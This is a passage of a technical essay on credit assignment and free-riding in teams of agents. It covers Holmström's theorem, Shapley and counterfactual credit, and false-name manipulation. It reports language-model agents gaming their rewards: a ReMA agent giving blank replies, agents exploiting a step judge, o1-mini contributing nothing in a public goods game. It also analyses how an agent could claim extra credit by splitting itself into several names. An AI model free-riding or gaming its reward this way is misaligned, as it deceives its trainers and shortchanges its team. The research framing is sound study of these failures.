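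Many current methods don't meet those conditions. In CCPO, the Thinker always writes before the Solver, and in SHARP the planner decides when to call a worker. Both compute credit after the final answer, so no agent can improve its credit by changing its place in the order. The risk is greater in teams whose agents choose their own tasks from a shared list and earn a reward whenever one of them completes an item. An experiment could isolate the effect by training two such teams on the same jobs, one with rewards on arrival and the other with the same kind of credit computed at the end. It would then compare how many steps pass before any agent starts.

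## Free-riding when the reward is shared out

An agent can leave work to others without waiting for them to start, simply by doing less. Whether it gains by this depends on how much of the team's result goes to the agent that produced it. Suppose the three-agent job is worth 12 as before, but each working agent now loses 5 from its own reward. Two workers produce 12 and lose 10 between them, so the job is worth doing. But if the designer splits the 12 equally among all three agents, each worker receives 4 and loses 5. A worker does better to stop, and the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody works.

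| Reward when A and B work | A and B each get | After the cost of 5 | C gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4 | −1 | 4 | 12 |
| Shapley credit | 6 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Counterfactual credit | 12 | 7 | 0 | 24 |
| Team reward | 12 | 7 | 12 | 36 |

Splitting the score made no difference in the opening section, but it does here, because the designer divides the score of 12 by three without reducing what an agent loses by working. Counterfactual credit restores the incentive to work, but the credits add up to 24 for a job that produces 12.

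### Holmström's theorem

The problem extends beyond equal splits. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) studies teams whose members choose how hard to work when only the team's total output can be observed. It proves that no rule for dividing exactly that output among the members makes all of them work efficiently.

Border (2004) sets out the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. Let $a_i$ be the effort of member $i$, $k_i(a_i)$ its cost and $x(a)$ the team's output. Output rises smoothly with everyone's effort, without increasing returns, and costs rise smoothly too. A sharing rule gives member $i$ an amount $s_i(x)$ that depends only on the output, and the shares add up to $x$.

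Efficient effort maximises output minus total cost. At that point, a little more effort from any member adds as much output as it costs:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = k_i'(a_i).$$

Member $i$, however, maximises $s_i(x) - k_i(a_i)$, and so stops where

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = k_i'(a_i).$$

Both equations can hold only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, which means that member $i$ gets all of any extra output. This must be true of every member at once, but the shares add up to $x$, so their slopes add up to 1. A team of two or more therefore can't meet the condition.

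Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only rules whose payments change smoothly with output. The full proof also covers rules that cut pay suddenly when output falls short, which a designer might prefer. Suppose output is slightly below the efficient level, by $\epsilon$. Any of the $n$ members could have caused the shortfall, and the one that did saved about $\epsilon$ in effort. To deter everyone, the rule has to cut each member's pay by at least that much, or about $n\epsilon$ in total. But a rule that pays out everything the team produces can cut total pay only by the missing $\epsilon$.

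The loss from free-riding can be large. Suppose output is the sum of everyone's efforts, and an effort of $a$ reduces a member's payoff by $a^2/2$. The efficient effort is 1 each, so ten members should produce 10. Under an equal split, each member gets a tenth of what it adds and chooses an effort of 0.1. The ten together produce 1, as much as one member would produce working alone and keeping all the output.

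An unequal split may work better than an equal one. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, analyse a manager who can pay only according to the project's outcome and wants to keep as much of the revenue as possible. When higher pay makes one member work harder, colleagues whose efforts complement that member's work harder too, while those whose efforts are substitutes have a reason to free-ride. For one family of production functions, they find that the best contract concentrates pay on the most productive members when efforts are close substitutes, and spreads it more evenly when efforts are strong complements.

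### Ways round the theorem

The simplest way out is to stop paying out exactly what the team produces. Border describes a rule that pays each member a bonus larger than its cost if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. With two members in the example above, the target is 2, the efficient effort costs each of them 0.5, and a bonus of 0.75 is enough. Neither gains by slacking, since even a small shortfall loses it the whole bonus. (If neither works, neither can gain by starting alone, so that is an equilibrium too.)

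Someone outside the team has to keep the remaining 0.5, or the entire output if the team misses its target. Holmström concluded that the free-rider problem gives an owner the job of running incentive schemes that don't balance the budget, and that this may give firms partly owned by outsiders an advantage over partnerships.

The theorem also relies on members being able to cut their effort by small amounts. In the three-agent job an agent either works or doesn't, and a balanced rule can succeed by promising A and B 6 each if the job gets done, and C nothing. A and B then each make 1 by working and lose it by stopping. Legros and Matthews (1993) show in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships* that most partnerships with a finite number of possible actions can reach full efficiency, as can those in which the scarcest contribution limits the output. Many others can come close if one partner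 occasionally takes an inefficient action on purpose and the partners can bear large enough fines.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, proposes a harsher rule for teams whose members dislike risk: a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one member when output is low. It keeps the budget balanced and can achieve efficiency in more cases than any other balanced contract. It would be less useful for training AI agents, because standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward and so doesn't penalise risk.

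### When normalising credit brings the problem back

A trainer is in the position of Holmström's owner, except that nobody has to fund the extra 12 in counterfactual credit. The trainer can also avoid the problem by charging costs to the team instead of to the agent. If the full cost of 10 is subtracted before the reward is split equally, each of the three agents gets a third of 2, or a third of −5 if either A or B stops working, so the split gives neither worker a reason to stop. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is trained this way, with a penalty for delay added to the team's reward.

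The problem returns if the trainer normalises the credits, dividing each by their sum so that they become shares of a fixed total. This does no harm in the three-agent job, where two workers each have a credit of 12 and each receive 6, half of the fixed total of 12, which still covers a cost of 5.

Now suppose that only A and B can do the job, that both are needed, and that it takes 8 units of effort from A and 1 from B, measured on the same scale as reward. The job is still worth doing, since it produces 12 and takes 9 units of effort in total. With full counterfactual credit, each gets 12 and both work. After normalising, each gets 6, so A stops working because 6 is less than 8. Shapley credit also gives each of them 6. A split of 9 to A and 3 to B would keep both working, but to choose it a designer would have to know how much effort the job takes from each agent, which can't be worked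 out from the credits.

CCPO and SHARP avoid this particular trap, because in neither method does one agent's credit come out of another's.

### Lazy agents in teams of language models

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under a shared reward as one of five recurring failures in language-model teams. The most detailed study, *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), examines ReMA, a training method in which two agents take turns on a mathematics problem. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and checks, and a "reasoning" agent carries out the steps. Every turn gets the same credit, based on whether the final answer is right.

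In one of their transcripts, the problem is to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent overlooks the second E and works out 2,520 by itself, when the right answer is 1,260. The reasoning agent replies with a blank and then gives 2,520 as the final answer.

To measure laziness more generally, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to everything an agent had written in one turn, then compared the model's predictions for the next turn with and without the block. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A small divergence means the blocked turn had little influence on the next one.

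Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. Accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, and instructions not to give trivial replies raised it to 75.6%. Those changes are only three and six questions out of 500, so the change in influence is better evidence of free-riding. Influence is still an imperfect measure of contribution, because a misleading message also changes what comes next.

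**The cause.** Holmström's explanation doesn't fit here, because neither agent bears a cost of its own. Both are in fact the same network with different instructions. Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the training formula, which divides the update for each turn by the number of turns $T$ in the dialogue. Its purpose is to stop long dialogues from dominating the training. If $Z_t$ is the update that turn $t$ would otherwise produce, the actual update is

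$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}.$$

Suppose two dialogues begin in the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four. If their updates are equally large before being divided by the number of turns, the opening turn of the shorter dialogue gets twice the reinforcement. Blank and copied replies tend to end a dialogue early. In the first 20 training steps, dialogues that contained them had fewer turns than the rest. The formula therefore unintentionally penalizes longer discussion.

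The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Zhang and colleagues say the bias also makes penalties milder for short failed dialogues than for long ones. Their formula implies the reverse, because dividing by a smaller number increases penalties as well as reinforcement. The division should therefore favor short dialogues only if they succeed often enough for the extra reinforcement to outweigh the extra penalties. Removing the division also reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it.

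**The remedy.** Their method, Dr. MAMR (for "Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right"), drops the division by $T$ and adds a reward for influence. For each turn $s_t$ it compares how probable the next turn is with and without $s_t$ in the record $h$:

$$\log \pi(s_{t+1} \mid h) - \log \pi(s_{t+1} \mid h \text{ without } s_t).$$

One comparison would depend heavily on the exact wording, so the method averages the result over turns with nearly the same meaning in other attempts. Zhang and colleagues call this measure "Shapley-inspired", but it averages over similar messages and not over sets of agents. (They also print the subtraction the other way round, which would reward turns for having no influence. This is presumably a slip, since both agents' influence rose in training.)

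With both agents more active, the dialogues grew longer, and the reasoning agent could get stuck on its earlier mistakes. Dr. MAMR therefore lets it discard everything it has written and start again. A restart receives a reward of +1 if deleting the text makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable, and −1 if it does the opposite. The influence and restart rewards each have a weight of 0.1 alongside the reward for the final answer.

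The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics tests for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Model size | Single agent, trained with GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7B | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14B | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

At every model size, the two-agent team did worse than a single agent when trained with ReMA and better when trained with Dr. MAMR. Training with ReMA was also unstable. Its reward on the 7B model fell to zero after about 150 steps, while training with Dr. MAMR stayed steady.

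Better credit explains only part of the gain. Dr. MAMR's model also learned to restart, using worked examples that Zhang and colleagues prepared with GPT-4o. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the full 7B method scored 52.3. With one change at a time, the score fell to 45.3 without the influence reward, 47.9 with the division by $T$ put back, and 50.6 without restarts. The influence reward therefore seems to matter most, although the paper doesn't report repeated training runs.

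Zhang and colleagues also tried giving each turn a score from a separate model that judges reasoning steps. Training collapsed within 30 steps, which they attribute to the agents exploiting the judge. But according to their formula, they added the score to the ratio that compares the new policy with the old one, where it could destabilise training however good the judge was, so the experiment is weak evidence about step-by-step scores in general.

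A shared reward doesn't always produce lazy agents. *Avalon-M1* trains every agent in a language-model team on one collective signal with no individual credit, and lets the agents learn their roles. It also cites earlier work in which agents with shared policy parameters, trained on the team reward alone, matched methods with individual credit on StarCraft tests. In a game of hide-and-seek that it cites, such agents developed a division of labour. ReMA's agents share parameters too, so sharing them isn't enough to prevent laziness. If the division by $T$ is a large part of the cause, as the missing-component tests suggest, then a trainer should check the training formula for terms that unintentionally penalize effort before adding individual credit.

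### Public goods games

Other research tests whether language models free-ride without being trained to. In a public goods game, each player decides how much of its money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, whatever each put in, so this is another case of the equal split. The group does best if everyone contributes everything.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same language model play 15 rounds of a game. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and could contribute to a pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6 and was split equally among the group. In a group of seven, a copy that contributes one token gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23. Before contributing, each copy chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or fine one another and a group whose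 members couldn't. The prompts explained the rules but didn't give the copies a goal.

In the table, a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer counts as free-riding. The last five rows are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
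| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

In the experiment on which this one was based, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. All the reasoning models contributed less than the other models, and o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to nothing. Its stated reason was often that, without fines or rewards, contributing 0 tokens maximised its own payoff. Only Llama and o1-mini were tested with different game settings and with the game retold as a story, and their behaviour changed little.

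These results don't fully support the headline claim that reasoning makes models free-ride. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o1-preview and the high-effort o3-mini each played only one game. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 12.6. Contributing nothing is also the right choice for a player that cares only about its own tokens, so the experiment partly measures which goal a model assumes when it isn't given one.

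Later results don't show a general drift towards free-riding. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares newer simulations with the usual human pattern, in which contributions start fairly high and decline. Of eleven models with complete results, seven contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less. Contributions from a simple program that gives when others do fell from 48 per cent of its money to 7 per cent, much as people's do. The models were, if anything, too cooperative to stand in for people. But these results don't predict what a model would do after training on its own payoff, where the equal split would reward it for contributing less.

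### Paying from a fixed budget

When rewards are real money, as when a video platform pays outside contributors or a search service pays publishers whose work AI agents use, the payer can't hand out 24 for a job worth 12. The payer often doesn't know the contributors' costs either. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) asks how well a payment rule can do under both constraints.

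In their model, each agent $i$ has a private cost $k_i$ and decides whether to take part. The payer has a budget $B$ and wants the participants $S$ to produce as much value $v(S)$ as possible. Payments can't be negative or add up to more than $B$. The payment rule is "cost-blind", meaning it depends on who takes part and what they produce, but not on their costs. Contributions are substitutes, and an extra participant never reduces the value.

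The first rule they study is normalised counterfactual credit. It pays each participant the fraction of the budget that matches its credit as a fraction of the total value:

$$p_i(S) = B\,\frac{v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})}{v(S)}.$$

With substitutes, the credits sum to no more than $v(S)$, so the payments stay within the budget. If every cost is below $B$, this rule always has a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each agent makes a definite choice instead of randomising. The proof uses a potential, as with ordinary counterfactual credit, but here the potential is not the team's value. It is

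$$\Phi(S) = v(S)\prod_{i \in S}\left(1 - \frac{k_i}{B}\right),$$

the value with a discount for each participant's cost. An outsider gains by joining when its payment exceeds its cost:

$$B\,\frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{v(S \cup \{i\})} > k_i \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \left(1 - \frac{k_i}{B}\right)v(S \cup \{i\}) > v(S).$$

Multiplying the second inequality by the discounts of the agents already in $S$ gives $\Phi(S \cup \{i\}) > \Phi(S)$. The same algebra in reverse shows that $\Phi$ also rises when an agent gains by leaving. Every profitable switch between groups that produce something therefore raises $\Phi$, so, as before, the switching has to stop. But it may take a very long time. Anagnostides and colleagues construct cases in which the number of switches grows exponentially with the number of agents.

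### How much value a fixed budget loses

Let $\lambda$ be the largest single cost as a fraction of the budget. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that any pure equilibrium $S$ satisfies

$$\frac{v(S^*)}{v(S)} \le \frac{2-\lambda}{1-\lambda},$$

where $S^*$ is the best group whose total cost fits the budget. When every cost is tiny compared with the budget, the loss is at most about half. When the largest cost is a tenth of the budget, the ratio can reach 2.11.

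The reasoning starts from the agents that stay out. If agent $i$ doesn't gain by joining, the inequality above fails, and rearranging gives

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \le \frac{k_i}{B - k_i}\,v(S).$$

Each outsider would thus add little relative to the existing value $v(S)$. Because contributions are substitutes, the outsiders in $S^*$ would together add at most the sum of what each would add alone. Their costs fit within the budget, so this sum is at most $v(S)/(1-\lambda)$. Adding $v(S)$ gives the bound.

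In a scaled-up version of their worst case, the budget is 10. One agent has no costs and produces 9. Ten others would each produce 1 at a cost of 1, so the payer could afford all eleven and get 19. But if only the first agent takes part, it receives the whole budget. If another agent joined, the total value would rise to 10 and that agent would receive a tenth of the budget. This would only cover its cost, so none of the ten has a reason to join. The payer gets 9 and spends the full 10 on an agent that would have worked for nothing.

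A cleverer rule might be expected to avoid this waste, but no deterministic rule that is cost-blind can guarantee a ratio below 2. The proof changes the costs behind the rule's back:

1. Give all the agents the same cost, $\lambda B$, and make each worth the same. Suppose, for simplicity, that $1/\lambda$ is a whole number $m$ and that there are $2m+1$ agents.
2. Find an equilibrium under the rule. Each participant must receive at least $\lambda B$, so there can be no more than $m$ of them.
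3. Pick $m$ of the agents that stayed out. Each would have received at most $\lambda B$ for joining alone, so these offers add up to no more than $B$.
4. Now lower the participants' costs to almost nothing, and set each of the $m$ outsiders' costs at or just above its offer. The rule can't respond, because it doesn't depend on costs, so the same agents take part as before.
5. The budget could now cover the participants and the $m$ outsiders together. Since there were at most $m$ participants, the best possible value is at least twice the actual one.

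If a single agent's cost can be as large as the budget, deterministic rules do far worse, and their worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of agents. The payer can do better by randomising. With probability one third, it announces that the whole budget will go to the agent that is most valuable alone, and otherwise it uses the rule above. If agents settle ties in the payer's favour, this secures at least a third of the best possible value on average.

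### Shapley payments from a fixed budget

Shapley payments look like the fairer choice. They pay agent $i$ the amount $B\,\phi_i(S)/v(S)$ and always use up the whole budget. Ordinary Shapley credit creates a potential game, so one might expect an equilibrium here too. Anagnostides and colleagues found a counterexample with four agents, even when costs are small relative to the budget. Agent 3 always wants to take part, but the others go round in a circle:

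- Agents 1 and 3 are in, and agent 2 joins.
- This lowers agent 1's payment below its cost, so agent 1 leaves.
- Agent 4 joins, and agent 2 leaves.
- Agent 1 comes back, and agent 4 leaves, which restores the starting group.

The problem comes from converting each agent's credit into a share of a fixed budget. When an agent joins, it increases the total value as well as its own credit, which changes everyone's share. In the example, none of the sixteen possible groups is stable.

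This matters less for agents that learn by trial and error. Suppose each agent learns without regret, meaning that over time it does at least as well on average as if it had always taken part or always stayed out. The agents' choices may never settle down, but Anagnostides and colleagues show that the best possible value is at most $2/(1-2\lambda)$ times the average value produced, if $\lambda$ is below a half. This factor is 2.5 when the largest cost is a tenth of the budget, and close to 2 when costs are very small. The bound holds for both kinds of payment.

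All these guarantees depend on the agents being substitutes for one another. In the three-agent job, two workers each have a credit equal to the full value, so the first rule would pay each of them the entire budget and spend twice what the payer has. The guarantees also depend on extra participants never reducing the value. If a participant can reduce the value and has no costs, payments that are never negative can't give it a reason to stay away.

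## Taking a larger share without adding value

Besides doing less than its part, as in the previous section, an agent can gain by claiming more than its share, at the expense of its teammates or the whole team. Counterfactual credit blocks the simplest ways of doing this but increases the reward for another.

### Joining a job that others have covered

Suppose A and B are already doing the three-agent job, which is worth 12 and needs two workers. Each worker bears a cost of 3. The table shows what changes if C joins them.

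| | C idles | C joins |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the job minus all costs | 6 | 3 |
| C's net reward under a team reward | 12 | 9 |
| C's net reward under Shapley credit | 0 | 1 |
| C's net reward under counterfactual credit | 0 | −3 |

Only Shapley credit gives C a reason to join. C's credit of 4 reduces A's and B's credit by the same total, and C's work has a cost of 3 but adds nothing to the team's result. Two workers would be enough, but under Shapley credit the only equilibria are all three working and nobody working.

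With more agents available, the waste can grow until the job yields no net value. If $k$ agents work, each gets a Shapley credit of $12/k$. Working costs each agent 3, so a third worker gains 1 by joining and a fourth breaks even. The four workers' costs then add up to 12, the full value of the job. If working cost only 1, agents could keep joining until there were twelve, and their costs would again total 12.

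### Posing as several agents

Even without a teammate's job to join, an agent can increase its share by joining its own job a second time. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the basic example. Two sellers, A and B, offer equally good data to a buyer who needs only one copy, so each has a Shapley credit of 1/2. If A sells the same data again under another name, there are three interchangeable sellers with 1/3 each, and A collects 2/3. With nine names, A would collect 9/10. The buyer's model is no more accurate and the total payment is the same, so A's gain comes entirely from B. *A Marketplace for Data* concludes that Shapley's kind of fairness is inadequate for goods that anyone can copy freely.

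The symmetry axiom is partly responsible, because a copy under a new name looks like one more interchangeable agent.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested this with a real classifier. One party held examples of the digits 0 and 8, another held 2 and 8, and their combined data trained a model to tell 0, 2 and 8 apart. The second party then added up to four copies of its own data under new names. When the value function was the model's accuracy, the second party's combined Shapley credit rose with the number of copies and the first party's fell. A value function designed to withstand copying kept the two parties' credit equal.

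An agent can also split its work among several names instead of duplicating it. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies this in committees whose members can hold different numbers of votes. Suppose three members hold 2 votes each, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. One of them then splits into two members with 1 vote each.

| Votes needed to pass a motion | Index before the split | Combined index after |
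|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose three members have 2 votes each, and one of them splits into two members with 1 vote each. A member's power is the share of voting orders in which its votes are the ones that pass the motion. If a motion needs all 6 votes, all four members are necessary and each has a quarter of the power, so splitting raises the original member's share from a third to a half. If a motion needs 5 votes, a member with 1 vote is pivotal only when it votes third, after both of the larger members. This happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so the two new members together have a sixth of the power, half of what the original member had.

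Aziz and colleagues prove that a player who splits in two can at most double their index, but can also cut it by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of players. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) allows several large players to split into many names each, and shows that their combined index still can't exceed twice their share of the votes.

Working out whether a profitable split exists is computationally hard in general. This offers little protection, because Aziz and colleagues also give an efficient method for cases where the numbers of votes aren't too large, and an agent that learns by trial and error would only have to find one split that worked.

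### Which rules resist false names

Whether an agent gains credit by using a second name depends on the credit rule and on how the agent's work relates to everyone else's. The next table shows A's combined credit with one name and with two, for a job worth 12. The last column uses the Banzhaf value, an alternative to Shapley credit. It averages an agent's marginal contribution equally over all sets of the other agents, while Shapley credit averages it over orders of arrival.

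| What A does under a second name | Shapley credit | Counterfactual credit | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies work that B can also do | 6 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
| Copies work that only A can do | 12 → 12 | 12 → 0 | 12 → 12 |
| Copies its part of a job that also needs B | 6 → 4 | 12 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
| Divides its part of a job that also needs B into two necessary pieces | 6 → 8 | 12 → 24 | 6 → 6 |

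Counterfactual credit never rewards a copy, because the team can do without either version. But if A divides necessary work into two necessary pieces, its reward doubles, because the job would fail if either piece were missing. With ten pieces, A would receive 120 for its part in a job worth 12. Splitting work can also raise A's Shapley credit, but never above 12, because Shapley credits must add up to the job's value.

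Under the Banzhaf value, two names always earn exactly what one name would. To see why, call A's names 1 and 2, let $T$ be any set of the other agents, and write $T1$ for $T$ with name 1 added. Each name is equally likely to find the other present or absent, so their combined credit for joining $T$ is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(T1) - v(T) + v(T12) - v(T2)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(T2) - v(T) + v(T12) - v(T1)\bigr] = v(T12) - v(T).$$

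The right-hand side is what A would add to $T$ under a single name.

When A copies work that B can also do, A still gets 6 but B falls from 6 to 3. The credits then total only 9 instead of 12, which violates efficiency. If a payer scales the credits up to total 12 again, A gets 8 and so gains by copying.

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) makes the same trade-off with a "Robust Shapley value", which lowers some of the weights in Shapley's formula. It keeps symmetry, additivity and the null-player rule, but the credit it assigns may add up to less than the full value. The paper also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that credit rules resist copying better when they put more weight on what an agent adds to larger groups. Counterfactual credit fits this pattern because it puts all the weight on the largest group. The last row of the table shows why resistance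 to copying isn't enough.

In most training runs the trainer decides how many agents there are, so an agent can't use false names. It could do so if it can start helpers that earn their own rewards. A trainer who knows which agent started which helper can treat an agent and its helpers as one and remove them together when computing credit. An open market has no record of who started each helper, and Aziz and colleagues consider false names virtually impossible to detect in anonymous settings such as the internet.

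### Paying publishers for what AI agents read

Shapley payments are already in commercial use. In May 2026, former Twitter chief executive Parag Agrawal launched Index through Parallel Web Systems, a service that pays participating publishers when AI agents use their work (Nolan, 2026, *Parag Agrawal’s AI startup wants to pay publishers*). Parallel (2026) calculates the payment by estimating each source's Shapley value at the moment an agent does a piece of work. Content that is hard to replace earns more, and site owners can see which queries their pages help answer and how unique their contribution is.

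As with the two data sellers, if two sites report the same fact and an agent needs it once, each site's Shapley value is half of the fact's value. If one of the publishers put its article on a second site, its share would rise to two thirds, unless Parallel recognised the copy. A site that republished someone else's exclusive story would take half of the story's value without having found anything out. Parallel's announcement describes no safeguard against either. Identical text is easy to detect, but a language model can reword an article at almost no cost.

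Normalised counterfactual credit, the rule Anagnostides and colleagues studied for payments from a fixed budget, would pay nothing for either the copy or the original once a copy existed. The honest publisher would therefore do even worse than under Shapley credit.

Google is testing a scheme with a similar aim, which pays publishers when Google judges that their content contributed significantly to an AI-generated answer (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). Publishers see a monthly figure but not how Google calculated it. Secrecy makes the formula harder to exploit, but it also prevents publishers from checking whether someone else is exploiting it.

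### Choosing the route that brings more credit

So far the agent's method of working has been fixed. In practice, there is often more than one way to reach a result, and who deserves the credit can depend on the method. For example, a programmer can build on an existing library or write a replacement. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) call the person who makes this choice the creator. They prove that, under a reasonable definition of "fair", fair credit can't lead the creator to choose the method that is worth most to everyone.

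Let $v(S, x)$ be the value that a set $S$ of players contributes to the result when the creator takes route $x$. The value to everyone is $v(N, x)$. A credit rule considers these values for all possible routes, along with the route $r$ that the creator actually took, and gives each player $i$ a credit $\phi_i(v, r)$ that can't be negative. Doron-Arad and Mossel ask for three things:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to $v(N, r)$, the value of the actual result.
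- **Nullity:** a player that adds nothing to any group by any route gets nothing.
- **Submodularity:** overlapping contributions don't earn extra credit when considered together. For any two value functions $v$ and $w$,

$$\phi_i(\max(v,w), r) + \phi_i(\min(v,w), r) \le \phi_i(v, r) + \phi_i(w, r).$$

Any rule that satisfies Shapley's additivity axiom is also submodular, so the result covers Shapley credit.

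The problem can arise with only two players. Suppose A, the creator, can write its own code, which would be worth 1 and due entirely to A. It could instead use B's library, which would give a result worth 12, all of it due to B.

| Route | Value to everyone | A's credit | B's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writes its own code | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A uses B's library | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A earns more by writing its own code, but everyone together loses 11. The 1 could also be 0.01, so the creator might choose an arbitrarily small fraction of the best value.

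An obvious repair would be to give A some credit for having passed over the worse route. The proof shows that the axioms don't allow it:

1. Split the value function into two parts: $v_r$, which keeps the values for the route taken, and the remainder, which keeps the values for all the other routes.
2. The remainder is worth nothing on the route taken, so its credits must add up to 0 by efficiency. No credit can be negative, so each of them is 0.
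3. Wherever one part is positive the other is zero. Their maximum is therefore $v$ itself, and their minimum is zero everywhere. Submodularity then gives $\phi_i(v, r) \le \phi_i(v_r, r)$ for every player.
4. By efficiency, the credits on both sides add up to the same total, $v(N, r)$. If any player's credit were lower on the left, another's would have to be higher, which step 3 rules out. So all the credits are equal.

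Credit therefore can't depend on routes that the creator didn't take. When A uses the library, only the library route counts, and A gets no credit because it adds nothing to that route.

The same thing happens when both routes are equally good. If A's own code were also worth 12, A would get 12 for writing it and 0 for using the library. Writing its own code would then shift all the credit from B to A without making anyone better off.

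The example makes the extreme assumption that A contributes nothing by putting the library to use. If the library is worthless until somebody builds on it, A and B are both necessary and Shapley credit gives them 6 each. A would then choose the library over writing its own code worth 1. But if its own code were worth 7, A would still write that instead, even though using the library would produce a result worth 12. A makes the wrong choice whenever its solo work is worth more than its share of the better result.

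Doron-Arad and Mossel also describe a rule that keeps efficiency and nullity and still leads the creator to the best route. It divides the value of the actual result equally among all "influential" players, those who would add value to some group by at least one route, even one the creator didn't take. In the example, A and B are both influential, so A gets 0.5 for its own code and 6 for using the library. A's choice doesn't change the number of influential players, so A always gets the same fraction of the value and gains most by making the result as valuable as possible.

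This rule gives up submodularity, and with it most of the connection between credit and contribution. A gets 6 for using a library it didn't help write. A third programmer whose code could have added 0.01 to a route nobody took would get 4, the same as A and B. Each false name would count as another influential player, so copying would increase a player's share. If players also choose how hard to work, an equal split brings back the free-riding described in the previous section. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare the rule to citations and lists of software dependencies, which acknowledge earlier work without measuring how much it contributed.

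Counterfactual credit can also escape the theorem by giving up efficiency. Suppose nothing would get built without A. A then gets credit of 1 for writing its own code and 12 for using the library, so it chooses the library. This works because the baseline is the same for both routes. If the trainer imagined A's absence separately for each route, the library would still be worth 12 without A, and A's credit for choosing it would fall to 0. The baseline would then depend on A's choice, which violates the first assumption needed for credit and outcome to agree.

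### A team that learned to report contradictions

The theorem describes a calculating creator and wasn't tested on trained agents. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence on how the credit rule affects what a team of language models reports finding. The researchers planted 20 contradictions in collections of software documentation and had copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, search for them. The team's answer was every pair of passages that any member reported as contradictory.

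Three scores measure the quality of such a list. If it contains $r$ different claims, of which $h$ are true, and there are $t$ contradictions to find, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{h}{t}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{h}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2h}{r+t}.$$

The $F_1$ score combines the other two, and He and colleagues used it to measure success in training. They trained teams of four for 40 steps and tested on 16 new collections. All figures are percentages.

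| Reward in training | Recall, four agents | $F_1$, four agents | Precision, four agents | Precision, eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 6.2 | 10.5 | 33.3 | 33.9 |
| Own success | 5.5 | 7.7 | 12.2 | 9.4 |
| Team reward | 8.3 | 10.9 | 15.3 | 16.0 |
| Shapley credit | 9.2 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 49.7 |

Training agents on their own success made the team worse on every measure, even though an agent trained this way more than doubled its $F_1$ when it searched alone.

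The explanation starts with a calculation of when a doubtful claim is worth making. Suppose a claim is true with probability $q$. Adding it to a list changes the expected score from $2h/(r+t)$ to $2(h+q)/(r+1+t)$, which is an improvement exactly when

$$q > \frac{h}{r+t} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

The better a list is, the surer an agent has to be of a claim before adding it improves the list's score. An agent's own list is usually much weaker than the team's. Suppose four agents have each reported two true contradictions, all different. Each agent's own $F_1$ is 4/22, or 0.18, while the team's is 16/28, or 0.57. Adding another claim raises the agent's score on average if the claim has more than a 9 per cent chance of being true, but it raises the team's only if the chance is above 29 per cent. An agent rewarded for its own success will therefore add a claim with a 20 per cent chance of being true,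 which lowers the team's score on average.

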